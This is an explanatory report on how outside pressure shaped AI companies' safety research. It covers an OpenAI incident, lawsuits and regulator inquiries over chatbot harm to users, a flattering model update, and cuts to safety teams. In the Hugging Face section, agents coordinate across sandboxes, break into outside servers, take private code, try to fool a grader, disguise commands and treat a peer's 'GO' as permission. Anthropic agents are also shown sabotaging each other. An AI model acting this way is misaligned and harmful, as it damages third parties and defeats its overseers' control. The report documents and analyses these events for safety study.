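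The companies had published some research on the risks of interacting agents by mid-2026, including Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, and may have published more after March 2025, when the count by Strauss and colleagues stopped. But a company could take agents seriously and still think about them one at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a task for a long time and that failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The problem in that case was the persistence of one model. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day before it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

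### The attack

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent received software with a flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept the agent off the internet and away from the other agents.

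Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents could use. Other agents found the request and replied.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of what followed. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use. The attackers ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report, downloaded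 four private code repositories.

The attack was useless even for cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and expected a grader to check whether they had found each flag in the intended way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags without the attack.

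Much of this behaviour would be hard to find in a test of one agent. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to risk their own tasks to gain information for the rest. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, although some agents refused and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

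Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the study period.

### Warnings inside the company

OpenAI had evidence of this behaviour two months earlier. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June an alert led staff to a group of ExploitGym agents that were communicating through the shared service, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The service broke down under the load on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response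 did not yet understand that agents were communicating on this scale, or why it mattered. Of the three kinds of neglect, this is closest to research not acted on, though staff had only scattered observations that nobody had turned into a study.

One could argue that OpenAI needed better discipline more than new research. It already had software that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and flags signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for the ExploitGym tests. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

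But monitoring can't show why agents with no tools for working together went looking for each other. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from its multi-agent training, in which it deliberately let agents delegate and communicate. It reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common as the run went on. Researchers working on multi-agent safety could have asked in advance whether training agents to cooperate on permitted tasks makes them cooperate elsewhere. OpenAI's explanation is still a belief based on its own records, and testing it would require a controlled experiment that compares models trained with and without such tasks.

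### Six days on site

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. The investigators agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, in the first and third weeks of August, bringing the total to six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

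The investigators got much better evidence from their return visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which are records of each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not use them to work out how common participation was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They also had a copy of the messages and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

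Three people could not read all this in six days. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore had AI agents read the transcripts and report on them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They also made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators did not catch any of them lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

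The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else. All the examples the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better disguises. They also could not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

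The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Events before 26 June and after 13 July were out of scope, although agents had been exchanging messages since May and gained control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

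Their report is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did that week. But OpenAI's own account is the only source on why the agents had learned to behave this way, which matters more for preventing it.

### Pauses, safeguards and research

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. The attack was one reason for the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* points out that the pause also followed early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI also cites rapid progress in its internal research.

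It used the pause mostly for containment and monitoring. It isolated its sandboxes more strictly, restricted internet access and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures make it harder for a group of agents to do damage, but they don't reveal how groups behave.

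OpenAI says its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and that it is building training tasks to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. This is the change closest to multi-agent safety. If OpenAI carries it through, it will have reached the last step on the scale in the first section, a change in training practice. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the planned fixes, so their report cannot confirm that the fixes work. OpenAI also studied how unauthorised communication grew during training, which is new research on the neglected question, but it did so to explain an accident that had already happened.

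OpenAI also said that it wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with the largest run. This resembles a demand for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. A safety case for training would have to cover groups of agents explicitly. In July, agents shared whatever access they gained with each other, so evidence that one agent stays in its sandbox would not have been enough.

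Anthropic's study of groups of agents came out on 13 August, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it is weak evidence that the attack prompted new research elsewhere. Anthropic says it had already begun to study the subject, and that behaviour it had seen in real use prompted one of the experiments. In that experiment, three agents were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages. They sabotaged each other's work, sometimes by locking the others out of the computer. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

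### The attack and the earlier advocacy

OpenAI mostly credits the attack, which it says sharpened its focus on the behaviours involved. The order of events fits that explanation. Hammond and colleagues had made their requests seventeen months earlier, yet OpenAI still ran tens of thousands of agents at once without using the monitoring it already had. The agents' messages in May and June also led to little change. Then the agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. After that, OpenAI could hardly have treated the problem as an internal matter. Some of the work might have happened anyway, since OpenAI describes its new alignment training as an acceleration of existing work.

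Earlier safety research affected what happened next, mainly by producing people who could investigate. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across the major companies. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such cases, and the next day it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely match questions in the proposal, including the one about collaboration between copies of a model. METR wrote the proposal a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the proposal was partly a response to the attack. But an organisation with no experience of such cases could hardly have written it so quickly, or sent people to OpenAI's offices the day after.

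It is less clear that the advocates supplied the concepts. The attack closely fits Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion, but this doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI used the category. The company's plans instead follow the details of the attack. They cover agents that give their peers unauthorised orders, but not agents that fix prices without communicating or overload a system because they all behave alike.

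Anthropic's results suggest that this could cause problems. Agents need to be sceptical enough to reject a false report but trusting enough to accept a true one from a single dissenter, and Anthropic warns that simply making them more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. OpenAI wants its models to distrust instructions, which is narrower than distrusting information. OpenAI would have to test its models in groups to find out whether a model trained this way would still accept the decisive fact from another agent.

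## Psychological harm to chatbot users: lawsuits, regulators and company studies

Outsiders can see much less when a chatbot harms one person over months of conversation than they could after the attack on Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies and from families who believe that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death. The families' lawsuits raise questions that few researchers had studied: how many people talk to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, whether long use makes them more dependent on it, and whether a model trained on users' approval learns to flatter them or reinforce their delusions.

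Researchers outside the companies can do some work on dependence and flattery. For example, a university can pay volunteers to use a chatbot for a month, or train a small open model on approval ratings. But counting mental health crises requires access to conversations from a very large number of users, and as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* points out, only the companies have those records. A survey is a poor substitute. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a researcher would have to question about 143,000 randomly chosen users to reach 100 of them, and someone losing touch with reality may not report it.

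OpenAI did some of its research before any of these families sued it and some afterwards, so the order of events matters.

| Date | Outside pressure | Company research and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | | OpenAI collects data on emotional use of ChatGPT |
| March–April 2025 | | OpenAI and MIT publish their studies |
| April–May 2025 | Users complain about a flattering update; a judge lets a suit against Character.AI proceed | OpenAI withdraws the update and explains which tests it lacked |
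| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards can fail in long conversations |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI publishes estimates of users in crisis and adds new tests |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| January–February 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle; a California court coordinates twelve suits against OpenAI | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from its consumer app |
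| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general and more families sue OpenAI | |

### The study of emotional use

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of real conversations with a randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran jointly.

For the analysis, a language model read more than 3 million conversations and answered set questions about each, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. No person read the text. The researchers concentrated on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They then examined about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English more closely. Most of these people rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use. The top tenth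 showed such signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a survey in November 2024. Power users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. These results do not show whether the chatbot changed anyone. Phang and colleagues followed power users over time and found that a small number became more emotional in their conversations, but could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives had caused the change.

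*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. The researchers asked participants to use GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. To get better evidence about causes, they randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. About 109 people finished in each of the nine resulting groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

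On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The voice groups reported less dependence than the text group after the researchers adjusted for time spent, but this advantage faded with heavier use. This was a surprise because OpenAI had focused on voice mode, expecting speech to affect people more.

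People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it. It is unclear whether longer use caused this, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial is also weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28. To find out whether long use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign the amount of use and include people who use no chatbot.

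### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after users complained. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake in unusual detail.

OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during training. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their clicks can learn to agree. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

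This supports the worry about training on approval, but not conclusively. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. A proper test would compare two copies of the model, one trained with the thumbs-up signal and one without.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured whether they liked the model, which they did. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

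OpenAI had research on emotional reliance but had not made it part of the release process. Phang and colleagues' paper, published that same spring, described how a model might exploit social cues to get better ratings. Among the three kinds of neglect, this case is an example of research that was done but not acted on.

The AI Disclosures Project, which produced *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argues in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) that OpenAI rushed the update out to protect its market share. The post also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who disagrees and considers the update an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping users engaged. Lambert may be right about the motive, but a thumbs-up signal can reward flattery even if nobody at the company wants more engagement. The post goes too far when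 it claims that all of OpenAI's alignment research ignores real-world use, since the company's study with MIT had just come out.

Phang and colleagues also held that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which is reasonable. But OpenAI routinely tested updates on some of its users to see whether they liked them, so it had regular experimental evidence about users' approval and very little about their well-being.

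### The families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. She sued the service's developer and Google. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* describes what followed. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and similar ones in Texas, Colorado and New York. They promised new safety features for users under 18 but did not announce financial terms.

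The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they claimed wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and that OpenAI published a post about its safeguards the same day. According to News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that month that ChatGPT may at first direct a suicidal user to a helpline, but that this safeguard can fail as the conversation goes on.

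OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In November it told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot, and that its terms of service forbid asking the chatbot about self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The full chat logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account against them.

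Seven more suits followed that November. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI had used in the trial and made more flattering in April 2025. They were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

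More families sued OpenAI in October 2026. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy led him towards suicide. He died that April, about six months after OpenAI announced better safeguards. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until its safety is independently verified. This is in effect a demand for research, and a court could grant it whether or not OpenAI thinks the research is worthwhile. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two other new suits, in which the plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

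### Federal and state regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. The inquiry covered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Law Street Media reported that the agency wanted to know how the chatbots affect children and what the companies were doing to limit the harm.

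Such an inquiry can uncover research that a company has not released, but the company sends its answers to the agency, not directly to the public. In January 2026, six days after the Garcia settlement order, a lawyer at the firm that had represented Garcia filed a freedom of information request for the FTC's internal records on AI and harm to children. His request included staff assessments of the risk and communications with the companies.

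On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate, broader investigation of AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) links it to the recent incidents in which AI systems exceeded their instructions. The agency has not said whether it has found any violations.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of the accusations resemble those the states had settled with Meta in August over teenagers and social media, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits are closer to a single legal argument than to eight independent findings. The suits had barely begun at the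 end of 2026.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT.

These small shares amount to large numbers of people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplies the figure for psychosis and mania by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that month, and gets about 560,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so adding the two numbers would count some people twice.

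To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for matches. OpenAI warns that such a search will flag some people wrongly, and that this matters more when the condition is rare. Suppose 100 people in a million have a condition and a test is right 99% of the time, both for them and for everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100, but also 9,999 people without the condition, so only about 1% of the people it flags have it.

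OpenAI did not publish an error rate for its search or say how many conversations it had searched. The search missed some people, and outsiders can't tell how many, or how far the estimates are from the true figures. The most important question is whether ChatGPT made users' suicidal thoughts worse, helped or had no effect. Even a perfect weekly count could not answer it, because many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. It is also unclear how many of the same people return each week, so the weekly figures can't be turned into a yearly total.

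The same announcement reported that, on a set of difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The older version was therefore bound to score poorly, and some of the apparent gain probably comes from the choice of cases.

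Clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. This is better evidence than results graded by OpenAI's software, but the clinicians came from a network that OpenAI had set up, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Courts could in principle give outsiders the records they need. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to news organisations that were suing it over copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. OpenAI had wanted to search the logs itself and produce only a selection. A similar order in the coordinated cases would let the plaintiffs' experts make their own count, though it wouldn't by itself let them publish it. (Some laws give researchers a right to platform data without a lawsuit.)

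### What the pressure changed

OpenAI gathered the data for its study of emotional use before the families in these cases sued, so their suits cannot have prompted the study. The death of Garcia's son and wider concern about companion chatbots may have influenced it, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

OpenAI's tests for sycophancy clearly followed the failed update. In May 2025, almost four months before the Raines sued, the company admitted that it had no such tests and promised to add them. It also said then that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a more important part of its safety work.

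The October estimates are harder to attribute. They came two months after the Raine lawsuit and about six weeks after the FTC announced its inquiry, so the lawsuit and inquiry probably had some influence. But OpenAI had been using software to detect emotional conversations since 2024, and its tests for suicide and self-harm were even older. I think the pressure better explains when OpenAI published the figures than why it studied the subject. The pressure may also have sped up the use of the research. OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard part of its tests for new models only in October, seven months after Fang and colleagues' paper.

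Thubron credits the Raine lawsuit with several changes to ChatGPT, including a ban on discussing suicide with users under 18, but adds that OpenAI relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Critics had long called the model too agreeable, but companies also retire old models routinely, so the criticism may not be why OpenAI removed it.

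Independent evidence has lagged behind. Seven of the trial paper's eleven authors worked at MIT and the other four at OpenAI, which also supplied the accounts. Chalkidis and Søgaard's count of conference papers from 2025 suggests that few academics have filled the gap.

### Whether it is safer not to know

The legal risk that Delaney and Guest saw in model organisms applies here too, because a claim that a company failed to warn people of a danger depends partly on what the company knew. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to stop or pause the federal case, partly because a failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI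 federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about violence towards others.

OpenAI's own publications could therefore help some plaintiffs. It admitted in May 2025 that it had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In the Raine case it argued, among other things, that the boy's use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable. That argument would be difficult to make in the Habib case, because by then OpenAI had estimated that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* accepts that disclosing usage data may expose companies to lawsuits, and suggests legal "safe harbours" to protect those that disclose in good faith.

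However, ignorance is a poor defence against a negligence claim, because negligence also depends on what a careful company should have foreseen. Law Street Media interprets the freedom of information request to the FTC to mean that, if the agency's staff had already identified emotional dependence in children as a risk, plaintiffs could argue that companies were on notice and that safer designs were available. Published research can similarly put a whole industry on notice. After OpenAI and MIT reported that heavier users were more dependent, other chatbot companies could hardly claim to be unaware of the question.

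Product liability further weakens the argument for ignorance, because a plaintiff who can prove that a product's design is defective generally doesn't have to prove that its maker knew. It therefore matters whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI told a Florida court in October 2026 that it isn't, in a case about a mass shooting, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If judges agree, more will depend on negligence, and so on what OpenAI knew or should have known.

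A company probably takes the greatest risk if it studies a harm, confirms it and then does nothing. It can avoid this by publishing a problem together with its solution, as OpenAI did in October 2025, or by not studying problems it doesn't want to solve. Dependence is the obvious candidate for such neglect, because one remedy is for people to use the product less.

### The comparison with tobacco

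National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) mentions tobacco in describing how the complaints against OpenAI grew into large-scale litigation. American cigarette companies had evidence from their own research that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer, but publicly disputed both for decades. In the 1990s, lawsuits by Minnesota and other states forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers still use to study what the companies knew and when.

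The comparison shows what a lawsuit can do about withheld research, but no public evidence so far shows that OpenAI hid a finding of that kind. OpenAI published its study of emotional use before the families sued, and published its estimates of users in crisis while fighting them in court. Facebook may be a closer parallel for the danger. The AI Disclosures Project points out that Facebook withheld internal research on how its engagement-driven algorithms harmed users.

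Tobacco's harms were also easier for outsiders to study. By the 1950s, doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer without the industry's help, by asking patients about their habits and following them over time. People can say roughly how many cigarettes they smoke, but researchers need the conversations themselves to know what a chatbot told someone over several months. Internal documents might therefore matter more in the chatbot cases than they did for tobacco.

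The documents might also come out too late to be of much use. Cigarettes changed slowly, so a memo from the 1960s could still be relevant thirty years later. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT's consumer app for less than two years, and by the time a court releases documents about it, they may have little relevance to the models people are using. A lawsuit can also end without making any documents public. Minnesota made public access to the documents part of its tobacco settlement, whereas the agreement between Character.AI, Google and the families is largely private. Families who have lost a child have good reason to accept such terms, even if the research stays inside the company.

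## Resources, publication rules and dismissals inside the companies

A company may drop a research question because managers refuse a team the computing power it wants, the team's members leave, or a release date arrives before anyone has done the tests. Researchers may also give up a topic because they expect trouble getting a paper approved, or fear losing their jobs if they discuss it with outsiders. All of this can happen without the company producing a secret report that a court could make public. Nearly all the documented episodes come from OpenAI, but that may partly reflect how many of its former employees talk to journalists, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI is worse than its rivals.

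### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and gave it four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its alignment team, led the new team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Compute means capacity on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

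The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so if the company's total later quadrupled, the promised fifth would be only 5% of it. The timetable was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team, one of whom said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem, not specifically for the Superalignment team. It called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work as well.

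All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. Managers reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

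Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then depends on the timetable. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. At an even 5% a year, the team should have had about 4% by May 2024, when OpenAI ended it after ten months. If The New Yorker's figure refers to the same total, it falls short of that pace but would fit a plan that left most of the compute for the fourth year, which the team never reached. Only OpenAI's records could show whether other teams made up the difference.

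Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse from that point, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for more chips. Another said there had been a shortage from the beginning. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its broader research.

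OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. A good argument for this emphasis is that researchers can check a claim about a model that exists. The emphasis also favours the kind of safety research that companies were already publishing, and Delaney and Guest's analysis of incentives suggests companies would have done much of that research anyway.

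### Reorganised teams

Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August 2024, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work (The Decoder, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*).

Such departures don't necessarily end a line of research. Anthropic's founders were safety researchers who had left OpenAI. But people who leave lose access to the company's unreleased models and internal data, so they can't finish studies that depend on that access.

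In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts are compatible and differ mainly over whether specialists in several departments still count as one team.

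Spreading the specialists across teams may improve their work by putting them closer to the people who build the models. But the Superalignment team's experience suggests that safety researchers need a senior person who will fight for their share of compute. An organisation chart doesn't show which arrangement works better. It would help to know how many people work on each risk, how much compute they get and whether any of them can stop a release, but outsiders don't have that information.

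David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit in late September. He then wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

### Release deadlines

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, found this account in a letter from twenty House Democrats, who took it from The New York Times.

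If the report is accurate, the missing monitoring was more than an oversight, because employees had warned about the gaps. OpenAI's leaders may still not have understood how much the agents were communicating, since the warnings didn't mention agents talking to each other, but they would have found out through proper monitoring. The members of Congress also complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter left out the warnings.

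A release deadline can harm research more than a refusal, because a team can postpone a study without anyone deciding that the question is unimportant. The study moves to after the release, when the team is already preparing the next model. This may be why OpenAI did not test GPT-4o for flattery before the April 2025 update, although the company blamed the design of its review process, not a lack of time.

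Safety concerns sometimes override deadlines. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Two weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. However, this was after a public disaster, and the employees had given their warnings before that disaster.

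### Permission to publish

Miles Brundage led a team that worked on policies to prepare OpenAI and society for artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person at most tasks. When he left in October 2024, he said one reason was that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). He said another was that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry.

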